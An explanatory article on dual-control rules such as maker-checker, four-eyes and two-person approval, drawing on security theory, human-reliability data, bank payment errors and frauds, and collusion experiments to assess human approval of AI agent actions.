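# Maker-checker, four-eyes and two-person rules as models for human approval of AI actions

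## What a second person's approval is for

Dual control is any rule that prevents one person from completing an action alone. Banks apply it to payments, air forces to nuclear weapons, hospital pharmacies to medication orders, and software teams to code changes. Usually one person prepares the action and another must approve it before it takes effect. Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands or changing files, have adopted the same arrangement, in which the agent proposes a step and a human allows or refuses it. Whether the human's approval adds anything depends on conditions that the older fields encountered first, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

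The terms "maker" and "checker" come from banking. *Why Dual Approval Matters* (Kayhan, 2024), a guide for Citi's business customers, calls the person who creates a payment request the maker and the person who checks and approves it the checker. The terms can also apply to any other proposed action, and the maker may be a machine. A checker must be able to refuse the request, so a colleague who gets a copy of the payment afterwards is not a checker. Some banks add a third person, the approver, who finally releases the payment.

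### Reviewing an action and being present for it

Under the four-eyes principle, one person prepares an action and a second approves it before it takes effect. The *Four Eyes Principle* entry in Open Risk Manual, an online reference work on risk management, adds that the second person must be independent and competent. The review can happen hours later and in another building, because the checker looks at a record, such as a payment form, a credit file or a list of changed lines of code.

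The two-person rule works by presence. Two qualified people must be there while the work happens, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. Open Risk Manual gives the example of a missile crew, in which each of two operators can open only one of the two locks on the safe that holds the authentication codes. Each also has a launch key, and the slots for the launch keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. (The manual treats the two names as synonyms and keeps "dual control" for joint presence, so anyone reading across fields has to check which rule an author means.)

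A record contains only what the maker entered or a system logged, so a checker who reads nothing else may find no fault with an inaccurate form. Someone who is present sees the act itself and can interrupt it halfway, but this takes two people's attention for as long as the work lasts. Review takes much less. A permission prompt, the message in which an AI agent asks the user to allow or refuse one action, is a form of review because the user reads a description of a command and decides.

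Dual control is meant to catch honest mistakes and to stop abuse, and Kayhan's list of risks includes both. The mistakes include mistyped account numbers and breaches of internal procedure. The abuse includes theft by an employee, or by an outsider who has tricked one employee or taken over that employee's password. To catch a mistake, the checker has to know the work and look at the proposal. To stop abuse, the checker also has to be someone the maker does not control, with a separate login and nothing to gain from the payment. Two experienced colleagues may be excellent at finding each other's typing errors and still plan a theft together. A checker who barely reads the proposals may still deter a thief, who cannot know in advance how closely anyone will look, but is useless against honest mistakes, because people can't be deterred from mistakes they don't know they are making.

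### Two keys and separated duties

Computer scientists adopted the idea in the 1970s. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight principles for designing systems that guard stored data. One is separation of privilege, the principle that a mechanism needing two keys is more robust than one needing only one. They trace it to an observation by Roger Needham in 1973. Different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the data. The principle therefore guards against both mistakes and abuse. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people give the correct command.

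A two-key lock opens even if the second key-holder turns the key without checking anything, though, and inside a computer the "keys" can be any two conditions, with no human involved. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary has a separate term, "prescript", for a rule meant to prompt human judgment. People must follow a prescript before they get access, which creates an occasion to ask whether the access is needed. A human who approves an AI agent's action may supply the second key without judging the action.

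Another of the eight principles, psychological acceptability, is in tension with this. It calls for interfaces so easy to use that users apply the protection "routinely and automatically". That is right for a password, but when the task is reading a proposal, it comes close to describing formal approval, which is approval given routinely, without scrutiny that could have led to refusal.

Twelve years later David Clark, a computer scientist, and David Wilson, who worked at an accounting firm, published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that security research had concentrated on the military's worry about leaked secrets, while businesses worried more about falsified or incorrect records. Commerce had long relied on well-formed transactions, which are procedures that keep the books consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. It had also relied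 on separation of duty, now usually called separation of duties, which assigns the steps of a sensitive task to different people so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or fraud.

Clark and Wilson illustrate this with a purchase. One person authorizes the order, a second records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorizes payment. Someone who held all four jobs could pay a fictitious company for goods that never came. When the jobs are divided, no one can commit this fraud without conspiring with others. For the same reason, whoever certifies a software procedure as sound may not also run it.

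The warehouse clerk checks whether the goods have arrived rather than just approving the purchase order. Payment therefore rests partly on evidence that the person who placed the order did not supply, and comparing the records makes the control less dependent on a checker's vigilance.

How a computer should enforce separation of duties is less settled. Nash and Poland examined a commercial product, widely used for financial transactions, that separated duties under a sensible policy but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules. They also described dynamic separation of duty, in which the steps a person may take depend on what that person has already done. Under a maker-checker rule of this kind, an employee may prepare one payment and check another, but may not do both for the same payment.

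### How much a second checker catches

Suppose a checker misses one bad proposal in ten. If a second checker is equally good and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss a bad proposal is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A third such checker would reduce it to 0.001. Under these assumptions, an organization could reach any level of safety by adding more checkers.

The weak point is the assumption that the two people's errors are independent. Swain and Guttmann (1980) wrote *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* for analysts who had to estimate how often human error would disable a reactor's safety systems. They called full independence between a person and someone checking their work "most unusual". Usually there is some dependence, the degree to which one checker's miss makes the next checker's miss more likely. The handbook divides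 dependence into five levels, each with a formula for the probability of a second miss after a first.

| Dependence | Second miss, given the first | Value at N = 0.1 | Uncaught at N = 0.1 | Uncaught at N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.229 | 0.0229 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 0.005 |
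| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The three middle formulas raise the probability that the second checker also misses an error from N towards 1, by a twentieth, a seventh and a half of the distance respectively. At N = 0.1, an independent second checker stops nine in ten of the errors the first missed, while a highly dependent one stops fewer than half.

Dependence raises the miss rate proportionally more when the checkers are good. With N = 0.01, an independent pair would miss one error in 10,000, a pair with low dependence about six, and a pair with high dependence about fifty. Adding a third checker does not solve the problem. Swain and Guttmann make the simplifying assumption that each step depends only on the one just before it. Under that assumption, three highly dependent checkers with N = 0.1 still miss 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 3 errors in 100.

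Under their guidelines, dependence grows when two tasks are close together in time or place, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibility. Their example of the different levels is an income tax return. Someone who adds a column of figures from the top down, then checks it the same way, will probably repeat any mistake. Checking from the bottom up is better, but the same person may still misread a handwritten 3 as an 8 both times. Waiting a day and starting again without the earlier figures makes the arithmetic practically independent, but the person will probably misread an ambiguous instruction on the form in the same way. A tax firm that works from the client's own records cannot catch a false but believable expense, however good its arithmetic.

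A check is independent if the second person reaches a result without knowing the first person's answer, and primed if the second person has already seen or heard that answer. Approval of a finished proposal is primed almost by definition, because the proposal is the first person's answer. Three people approved Citibank's mistaken transfer of $894 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. All three had the same misunderstanding, so their checks were almost completely dependent on one another.

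These formulas show the general effect of dependence more reliably than they show its size. Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions because they gave believable results, after discarding a scheme that put low dependence a quarter of the way to certainty. They called the values interim, told analysts to prefer real data wherever it existed, and wrote the chapter mainly about successive tasks by one person. Yang and Park question how the handbook's values came about in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (THERP is the handbook's method). A newer model from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission starts from how a first failure changes the situation for the actions that follow. For a bank or a software team, the exact fraction matters less than the gap between the first row of the table and all the others.

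### What the second approval costs

Adding checkers also leads to more good proposals being refused. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models organizations whose reviewers sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. Suppose one reviewer accepts a good project with probability p and a bad one with probability q. If two independent reviewers must both accept, which Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, good projects pass with probability p² and bad ones with probability q².

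Suppose a single reviewer approves 90 percent of good proposals (p = 0.9) and 20 percent of bad ones (q = 0.2). Two reviewers in sequence approve 81 percent of the good proposals and 4 percent of the bad. The second reviewer removes four fifths of the bad acceptances but nearly doubles the share of good proposals refused, from 10 to 19 percent. In the opposite arrangement, a polyarchy, one acceptance is enough, so the other reviewer can still accept a proposal that the first rejects. This arrangement passes 99 percent of good proposals and 36 percent of bad ones.

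Which arrangement is better depends on how common bad proposals are and how large the loss from each kind of error is. Let a be the share of proposals that are good, G the gain from a good one and L the loss from a bad one. On average, adding a second reviewer gives up p(1 − p)aG per proposal and saves q(1 − q)(1 − a)L. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), an earlier version of the paper, uses the same two terms to choose between hierarchy and polyarchy. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of good proposals (p = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (q = 0.2). If half of all proposals are good, the second reviewer is worth adding once the loss from a bad proposal exceeds about 0.56 times the gain from a good one. If 99 in 100 are good, the loss has to be about 56 times the gain. These thresholds don't account for the reviewers' time.

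So the case for a second approval is strong where a bad action would be ruinous and weak for small everyday steps. Kayhan applies the same idea to payments, where customers short of staff can choose which types and sizes need a checker. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the analysis to the best number of reviewers and, for committees, how many members should have to agree.

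Two features of real offices change these results. In the model a refused project is lost, but in an office the maker can often correct a payment and resubmit it, so a mistaken refusal only causes a delay. If the maker can take the same unaltered proposal to another checker, however, the hierarchy becomes a polyarchy, in which one checker's approval is enough, and bad proposals are also more likely to pass. Reviewers may also depend on each other's judgment, in which case the second review stops fewer good proposals and fewer bad ones. If the second reviewer simply copies the first, 90 percent of good proposals and 20 percent of bad ones pass, the same as with a single reviewer.

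### Approval rate and detection rate

An approval rate near 100 percent does not by itself show that approval is a formality, because the rate depends on the quality of the proposals as well as on the checker. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are bad. A careful checker who refuses nine of the bad ones and passes every good one approves 99.1 percent. A checker who refuses ten proposals at random approves 99.0 percent and will usually catch none of the bad ones.

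The checkers differ in their detection rate, the share of bad proposals that a checker refuses, which is 1 − q in the notation above. This rate is 90 percent for the careful checker, 1 percent on average for the random one, and zero for someone who approves everything.

A low approval rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careful either. The reviewer with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 would refuse 107 of those 1,000 proposals and be wrong about 99 of them. Makers would justifiably complain, and a checker who is repeatedly told that refusals were mistaken will probably refuse less often.

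An effective check may raise its own approval rate. Sah and Stiglitz expect people who devise projects to favour those with a better chance of acceptance. If makers know that someone will read their proposals seriously, they should submit fewer bad ones, and the checker will have less to refuse. But the same incentive can lead makers to learn what the checker tends to approve, which is not always sound.

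A checker's detection rate is much harder to measure than their approval rate. Ordinary records show which proposals the checker refused, but not which approved ones were bad. Someone has to establish that separately, by tracing harm back to the approvals that allowed it or by planting known bad proposals and counting how many the checker stops. When bad proposals are rare, ordinary work also provides little evidence of how well a checker detects them. If one proposal in a hundred is bad, a checker who has handled 1,000 has seen about ten bad ones, and the difference between catching nine and catching seven could easily be luck.

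## Citibank's Revlon payment: three people approve the same mistake

On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. By mistake, it also sent them $893,944,008.52 of its own money, the full amount Revlon still owed on the loan. Three people had approved the transaction. Some of the lenders refused to return the money, Citibank sued, and the trial produced an unusually detailed record of what each of the three had seen and believed. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, repeats trial judge Jesse Furman's findings almost word for word.

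### An interest payment entered as a full repayment

In 2016 a group of lenders made Revlon a seven-year loan of $1.8 billion. Citibank was their administrative agent, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on. In August 2020 five of the lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one, and Revlon had to pay those five the interest that had built up. For administrative convenience, Revlon decided to pay interest to all the other lenders on the same day. None of them was supposed to receive any principal, the sum originally lent.

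Citibank processed loans in a program called Flexcube. The easiest way to enter this transaction correctly, and perhaps the only one, was to record it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, $894 million. That triggered interest payments to every lender. The principal would go to a "wash account", an internal account for entries in which no cash moves, and staff could then rebuild the loan without the five departing lenders.

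Flexcube sent every payment out by wire unless an employee overrode this default, because most of its payments went to outside parties. According to Citibank's manual, an employee who wanted to keep principal inside the bank had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account number for each. The three people who handled the Revlon transaction all believed that PRINCIPAL alone was enough.

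Flexcube's default made this misunderstanding far more expensive. If the software had kept money in the bank until someone released it, a forgotten setting would have delayed a payment.

### What each of the three saw

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval because three people, a maker, a checker and an approver, had to review each transaction. The maker and checker that day worked for Wipro, an Indian technology company, but handled only Citibank business. The checker was a team manager who had assigned the job to the maker. The approver was Vincent Fratta, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware.

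Revlon's money for the interest arrived at 4:54 p.m. The maker built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45, setting only the PRINCIPAL field to the wash account. He emailed the checker for approval and said the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to deposit accounts. The checker reviewed the entry, came to the same conclusion and emailed Fratta that the principal was "set to Wash". Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

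In each email, the writer described the result they expected, and the passages the court quotes don't mention FRONT or FUND. Both reviews were therefore primed checks. A permission prompt has the same weakness if the user reads only the AI agent's description of what a command is meant to do.

The three do seem to have read the payment before approving it, though. The checker reviewed the entry, and Fratta wrote the next morning that "all details in the front end screens" had led the team to believe the principal would stay in the bank. The screen showed the wash account beside a ticked box for principal. To someone who thought one box was enough, the entry would have looked correct, and rereading it more slowly would only have confirmed that. Anyone who compared the screen with the manual could have found the fault, but people rarely check a manual for a rule they think they already know.

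The three might still have caught one another's typing errors, such as a wrong account number. But a fourth reviewer who had learned the same wrong rule about which boxes to tick would not have caught that mistake.

The checker had one more chance to stop the payment when he carried out the final steps. A warning known as a "stop sign" appeared on his screen, reading "Account used is Wire Account and Funds will be sent out of the bank", with a prompt to confirm that he wanted to continue. The warning did not show the amount or whether the funds were interest, principal or both. The checker intended the interest to leave the bank, so he clicked "YES".

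The table compares the evidence that day with what a correct entry would have produced.

| Evidence | Correct entry | Actual entry |
|---|---|---|
| Emails among the three | Principal going to wash account | Principal going to wash account |
| PRINCIPAL field | Wash account | Wash account |
| FRONT and FUND fields | Wash account | Not set |
| Final warning | Funds will leave the bank | Funds will leave the bank |
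| Money leaving the bank | About $7.8 million | About $901.7 million |

Citibank had to send interest in either case, so a correct entry would presumably have triggered the warning too. A warning that appears whether or not anything is wrong gives the person reading it no reason to refuse. Only someone who knew the rule could tell from the two empty fields that the entry was wrong. Anyone would have understood the difference between $7.8 million and $901.7 million, but none of the three saw those amounts compared before the money was sent.

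Stating an amount in the warning would probably have helped, but only if it was the amount leaving the bank. At 6:53 p.m., after the payment, the maker sent the checker screenshots that listed $7.8 million of interest and $894 million of principal under "Amount Paid". He noticed nothing wrong, because he took the larger figure to be the entry in the wash account. He would have found it much harder to explain away a warning that $901.7 million was about to leave the bank.

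### The next morning's reconciliation

At about 9:00 the next morning, the checker began a routine reconciliation, comparing actual cash movements with expected ones. He used a program that listed "cash breaks", or discrepancies between the previous day's credits and debits. He soon found some surprisingly large breaks and realized that the lenders had received the principal.

The man who had clicked "YES" in the evening found the mistake himself the next morning. He had not yet learned the rule about the three fields, but he could now see the instruction's effect instead of having to predict it. He did not need to understand how Flexcube worked to notice that $894 million was missing.

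After discovering the failure, all three still believed their settings were correct and blamed the software. At 9:37 the checker wrote to Fratta that the principal had been set to wash but seemed to have gone out, and asked whether to report this to the technology staff. Fratta then warned his team, under the subject line "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work", that Flexcube was faulty. The maker sent technical support screenshots of the options he had selected. Fratta learned the real cause during the day. According to Banking Dive, a trade publication that covered the trial, he testified that he came to accept that the cause was human error and that "I was one of the humans responsible".

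Reconciliation catches a mistake only after it has happened, in this case about fifteen hours later. Citibank began asking for the money back around 2:25 that afternoon. Investment managers acting for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten other managers, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. They had a strong motive to keep it, since Revlon was deeply insolvent and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar.

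Judge Furman ruled in 2021 that these lenders could keep the money, under a rule that sometimes protects creditors who are mistakenly paid what a debtor owes them. In September 2022 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit vacated that judgment because the loan was not due for another three years and the managers had enough warning signs that they should have asked whether the payment was a mistake. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Second Circuit Reverses Ruling* lists four of these signs, including Revlon's inability to find nearly $1 billion and the lack of the advance notice that the loan contract required.

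The appeals court's criticism of the managers could also apply to Citibank's reviewers. Some managers had confirmed that the payment matched the debt, which it did to the penny. But an accidental repayment of the full balance would match just as well as a deliberate one. The managers could have found out which they had received by calling Citibank. At one firm, HPS, a fund administrator had noticed early on 12 August that the bank's statement did not mention the repayment of principal, but no one there called Citibank or Revlon to ask.

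### The $81 trillion error

In April 2024 the same bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, explains how. A filter for possible sanctions violations had blocked four payments, totalling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not.

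A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank processed the entry at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Staff reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

As with Revlon, the people who reviewed the instruction missed the error, and someone looking at its effect on the accounts found it. The second official's failure is harder to explain than Fratta's, because seeing that $81 trillion is wrong doesn't require knowing a rule about software fields. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, points out that the sum was more than one and a half times the market value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The official may have barely looked, which would make this a case of formal approval. Or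 the backup screen, which people familiar with the incident called cumbersome, may have displayed the number too badly for looking to help. Neither report describes what the official saw. Anna Kooi of the accounting firm Wipfli told Lake that the miss could indicate gaps in training or alert thresholds, or complacency about checking.

A computer can catch an amount like this with a simple upper limit. Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, told Lake that no payment of that size could have gone through, and that its "preventative controls" would have stopped any money from leaving. *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025) describes another error from the same month, in which an employee in the wealth-management business almost moved about $6 billion by pasting a customer's account number into the field for the dollar amount. The bank found that error on the next business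 day. According to FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error*, it has since introduced a companywide tool to help vet large, anomalous payments. Such a tool should work well on amounts that make no sense for the customer. The Revlon payment would be harder to catch, because $894 million was the exact balance of a real loan.

In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, fined Citibank $400 million for deficiencies in risk management, data governance and internal controls. Lake attributes the fine to the Revlon payment, while Banking Dive treats the payment only as a possible contributor, which better fits the breadth of the regulator's complaint. Regulators fined the bank another $136 million in 2024 for failing to correct problems with its data and risk controls. In October 2026 it was still under consent orders from regulators that require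 it to fix its controls. PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) reports that the bank hopes to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 to persuade regulators to lift the orders.

### Why the checkers' successes stay out of sight

Outsiders learned of these payments because the checkers had missed the errors. When a checker refuses a faulty payment, the maker corrects it and the public rarely hears about it. An internal report described by The Irish Times counted 10 "near misses" of at least $1 billion at the bank in 2024 and 13 in 2023. A near miss here is a wrong amount that the bank processed and then recovered, so the count leaves out errors that a checker stopped before processing.

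Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive figures for the industry. Several former regulators and bank risk managers said that near misses of more than $1 billion were unusual at American banks. That may reflect badly on Citigroup's controls as a whole, but its checkers' detection rate is still unknown, because they may have stopped ten other billion-dollar errors in 2024 or several hundred.

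The Revlon case is still good evidence that a shared false belief can defeat several reviews in a row, but it is much weaker evidence that reconciliation generally catches more errors than a checker does. The public hears of an error that checkers missed only if someone finds it later, so reconciliation is bound to look good in the known cases. An error that reconciliation also missed could still be in the bank's accounts.

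## Punjab National Bank and Bangladesh Bank: when one party holds both roles

Citibank's maker, checker and approver were three separate people, all trying to get the payment right. A maker-checker rule also has to stop someone who wants a wrong payment to go through, and that person can get around it most directly by acting as both maker and checker. Punjab National Bank in India accused its own employees of getting around its controls for years. At Bangladesh Bank, outsiders used stolen credentials to get around the controls.

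### How payment software separates the roles

Banks send each other many of their payment instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network with about 11,000 members that carries the instructions but doesn't move the money. To enforce maker-checker, a bank gives its employees separate accounts, each with its own password. One employee creates a message, and the software holds it until someone authorizes it from a second account. The bank can also cap the amount for each account, so that a large payment needs someone senior.

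But the software only compares accounts. An employee who knows a colleague's password can create a message, log out, log in again under the colleague's name and authorize it, and the log will show two people at work. (An AI agent that inherits its operator's permissions blurs the record in a similar way, because its actions may appear under the operator's name.)

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of banking regulators, warns in its guidance *Operational risk* (2026) that people or teams with conflicting duties may conceal losses and errors unless the bank adds dual controls or other countermeasures. The guidance defines dual control as requiring two or more separate entities, "usually persons". One person using two accounts would not meet this definition, but an inspector could not tell from the log alone that one person had used both.

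The guidance therefore supplements dual control with other controls, including clear authority for approvals, close monitoring of limits, restricted access to assets and records, and regular reconciliation. Banks should also investigate any business that earns far more than its risks would explain. Employees should spend at least two consecutive weeks away from their duties. Someone else then has to do the job, which may expose a fraud that needs regular attention.

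Rotating staff between jobs has the same effect for longer, and it separates makers and checkers who have come to trust each other too much. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) gives another reason for rotation in a passage about internal auditors, which says that doing similar tasks continuously may weaken critical judgement. That seems at least as likely for someone who approves payments all day.

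### Punjab National Bank

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, then India's second-largest state-owned lender, disclosed a suspected fraud of about $1.77 billion. It alleged that two junior officials at a Mumbai branch had sent unauthorized letters of undertaking over SWIFT between 2011 and 2017. A letter of undertaking is a bank's promise to repay credit its customer gets from another bank. Firms linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi and his uncle Mehul Choksi used the letters to borrow from overseas branches of mostly Indian banks, according to The Quint's *PNB Adopts Strict SWIFT Controls After Nirav Modi Fraud Case*, a Reuters report based on the bank's internal memos. Modi's lawyer and Choksi's firm denied any part in a fraud, and lawyers and relatives of the accused officials denied that the officials had done anything wrong.

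In *RBI's statement on fraud in Punjab National Bank* (2018), the Reserve Bank of India attributed the fraud to misconduct by "one or more employees" and a failure of internal controls. This was a regulator's early conclusion rather than a court's verdict, and it named nobody. It also left open whether two people had conspired or one person had acted as both maker and checker.

At the time, sending a SWIFT message at Punjab National Bank required two people. Indian press reports included an allegation that officials had shared passwords, which would have let one official both create and authorize a message. According to The Quint, a deputy manager issued more than 100 fraudulent letters with the help of one or more colleagues.

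The log could look the same whether the deputy manager used a colleague's password or the colleague knowingly authorized the letters, but the remedy differs. In the first case, no second person ever considered the letters, and a fingerprint reader might have prevented the fraud. A fingerprint reader would not have helped in the second case, because both people were using their own accounts.

Whoever authorized the letters, the alleged scheme also depended on being able to send them over SWIFT without full matching entries in Punjab National Bank's ledger. The officials allegedly bypassed Finacle, the bank's core software, by leaving the ledger entries incomplete. The overseas bank then had a promise of repayment that Punjab National Bank had not properly recorded. Reconciliation like Citibank's needs two records to compare, and an employee in Mumbai who looked only at the ledger would have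 had just one.

The bank changed its procedure within days. Clerks could no longer start a SWIFT message, and officers got limits that depended on their seniority. From 22 February, three different officers had to create, verify and authorize each message. A new unit, Treasury Division Mumbai, also had to check most branch messages against Finacle before re-authorizing them, and record any mismatch for the auditors.

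A third officer makes fraud harder, since a dishonest employee needs another password or accomplice. But this works only if a different person uses each account and is willing to refuse. The check against Finacle would work even if all three branch officers conspired, because someone outside the branch would notice a letter with no ledger entry. They could also make a false entry, but that would put the debt in the bank's books, where an auditor might ask about it.

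### Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, outsiders obtained the credentials that Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, used to authorize payments. They sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank kept a dollar account, 35 instructions to pay out a total of $951 million. *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist* (Kabir, 2023) explains that SWIFT authenticated all of them in the normal way. Giving the maker and checker separate credentials doesn't help against a thief who has both sets.

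Most of the money never left New York, because the Federal Reserve Bank flagged 30 of the instructions and paid only five, worth $101 million. The large sums had worried its staff, who tried to contact Bangladesh Bank, but it was the weekend in Bangladesh. By the time Bangladesh Bank discovered the problem and sent queries to New York, it was the weekend in New York.

One of the five payments was for $20 million, to a non-existent charity in Sri Lanka. Pan Asia Bank, the receiving bank, thought the amount too large for a country like Sri Lanka and referred it to Deutsche Bank, the routing bank. Deutsche Bank became suspicious of a spelling mistake in the request and stopped the payment, and Bangladesh Bank later got the money back. The other four payments, worth $81 million, reached a bank in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank's request to stop them arrived on a public holiday, and much of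 the money disappeared into casinos. Investigators later recovered about $18 million.

The banks that stopped payments had looked at the payments' size, destination and wording, and the stolen credentials could not make any of these more plausible. These banks also had their own staff and systems, which the thieves did not control. This was partly luck, though. The thieves might have kept the $20 million too if they had not made a spelling mistake, and the New York staff had doubts but nobody in Bangladesh was at work to answer them. An instruction that the checker can't confirm has to wait until the maker's office opens, which is a real drawback when most such instructions are genuine.

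Kabir recommends strict segregation of duties, among other measures. Segregation helps against an outsider to the extent that stealing the second credential takes separate work. If the same intruder can reach both credentials, the second account adds no protection.

### Are two officials harder to bribe than one?

Suppose a bank solves the password problem, so that every account has its own user. Someone who wants a corrupt payment now has to win over two people. If the two decide independently, the probability that both agree is the product of their individual probabilities, as it is for two reviewers in sequence. Much anti-corruption advice relies on this reasoning, which assumes that each person would refuse a bad proposal whatever the other wanted.

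*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants at the University of Munich. In each of ten rounds, a briber with 12 units of money could send some of it to an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. An official who accepted could then do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from the public, represented by other participants or by a donation to Doctors without Borders. The neutrally worded instructions did not mention bribery.

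In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two officials decided together, each with a veto. The pair first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they disagreed a second time, they could exchange typed messages for a minute, and if they still couldn't agree, the deal failed.

With a single official, 25 percent of possible deals succeeded. With two officials, the share rose to 47 percent when each received the full tripled bribe, and to 42 percent when they had to split it. If the two had decided independently, the share should have fallen, to about 6 percent if all officials were equally easy to bribe. The table shows how the successful deals came about, as shares of all possible deals.

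| First choices and outcome | Full bribe each | Bribe split |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed at first, deal succeeded | 24% | 22% |
| Disagreed at first, deal succeeded | 23% | 20% |
| Disagreed at first, deal failed | 9% | 18% |
| Agreed at first, deal failed | 44% | 40% |

If the first choices had been final, 24 or 22 percent of deals would have succeeded, about the same as with one official, though the officials might have chosen differently had they known there would be no second chance. The rest of the successful deals came from pairs in which one official first opposed the deal and then gave in. This happened in 73 percent of disagreements when each received the full bribe and 53 percent when they split it, even though either official could have stopped the deal by continuing to refuse.

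The messages help explain why. Of the 132 statements Schikora sorted, 56 percent argued for some way of earning more from the briber, while only about 12 percent mentioned the harm to others. Pairs also used the second person's intelligence to bargain better. They tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones, and some officials suggested refusing once so that the briber would pay more next time.

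*The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student's seminar paper from the University of Passau, separated the effect of letting two officials talk from the effect of having two officials. The 177 participants played in groups of one firm and two officials, and a bribe worked only if both officials accepted it. In one version, the officials could chat for 30 seconds first.

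Without the chat, individual officials accepted 50 percent of bribes, and both accepted in 25 percent of cases, as expected if they decided independently (0.5 × 0.5). With the chat, individual acceptance was almost the same, at 52 percent, but both accepted in 41 percent of cases. The two officials made the same decision 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent without the chat. Talking therefore had little effect on how willing the officials were to accept bribes, but it made their decisions dependent on each other. The stakes were tiny, since participants received snacks and the harm to society consisted of tearing up a blank sheet of paper. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to real bribery, but the difference between the two versions is more informative because Horten assigned people to them at random.

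Other results fit this pattern. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups, whose members could talk, were more corrupt than individuals in China and Germany, except among German women. In a 2018 experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, which Horten describes, two potential bribers could not communicate and both had to agree to pay. They paid fewer bribes than a single briber when the game was repeated, but in a single round the second person made no difference. This experiment is closer to a company trying to stop its staff from paying bribes than to a bank trying to stop its staff from taking them.

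### Pairs who gain by lying together

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied what two people do when a false report pays them both and, unlike in a bribery game, no outsider offers the money. The first player rolled a die in private and reported a number. The second player saw that report, then rolled another die in private and reported a number. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that many euros. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

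Honest players would match about 16.7 percent of the time. The pairs reported matches in 81.5 percent of rounds, and people who played both roles alone reported them in 55 percent. Ten of the 20 second players reported a match in every round. These ten included all five whose partner always reported a six, but only five of the other 15, so an openly dishonest maker may encourage a dishonest checker.

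When the second player earned a fixed €1 per round, matches fell to 41.5 percent, lower than for people working alone. On these figures, adding a second person increases lying if that person shares the gain and reduces it if they don't. But even with fixed pay, the pairs reported more than twice as many matches as honest players would have, so some second players were lying just to benefit a stranger. A checker who wants to please a colleague has at least as strong a reason to approve, even without a bribe.

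Weisel and Shalvi repeated the shared-gain and fixed-pay versions in the United Kingdom and got similar results. Wouda and colleagues repeated the shared-gain version and found a smaller effect, according to *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*.

The second player is an imperfect model of a checker because they report their own roll and never examine the first player's. In a bank, a conspirator also risks dismissal or prison, and each additional accomplice might confess. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 123 versions of such experiments, with 10,923 participants, and none of them punished lying. People lied together more in the laboratory than in field studies, and less when their lies hurt someone else. Both findings suggest that the rates among bank employees would be lower. But people also lied more when their partners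 did, and lying increased as a task went on, which is a reason not to keep the same maker and checker together for years.

To keep a checker's will independent, a bank can pay checkers the same whether or not they approve and change who checks whose work. It can also record every first refusal and send it to someone outside the pair, because an auditor who sees only the final approvals will miss objections that were later dropped. In Schikora's experiment, the officials at first disagreed on 32 percent of deals in one version and 39 percent in the other, and most of these objections disappeared after the officials saw each other's choices or exchanged messages.

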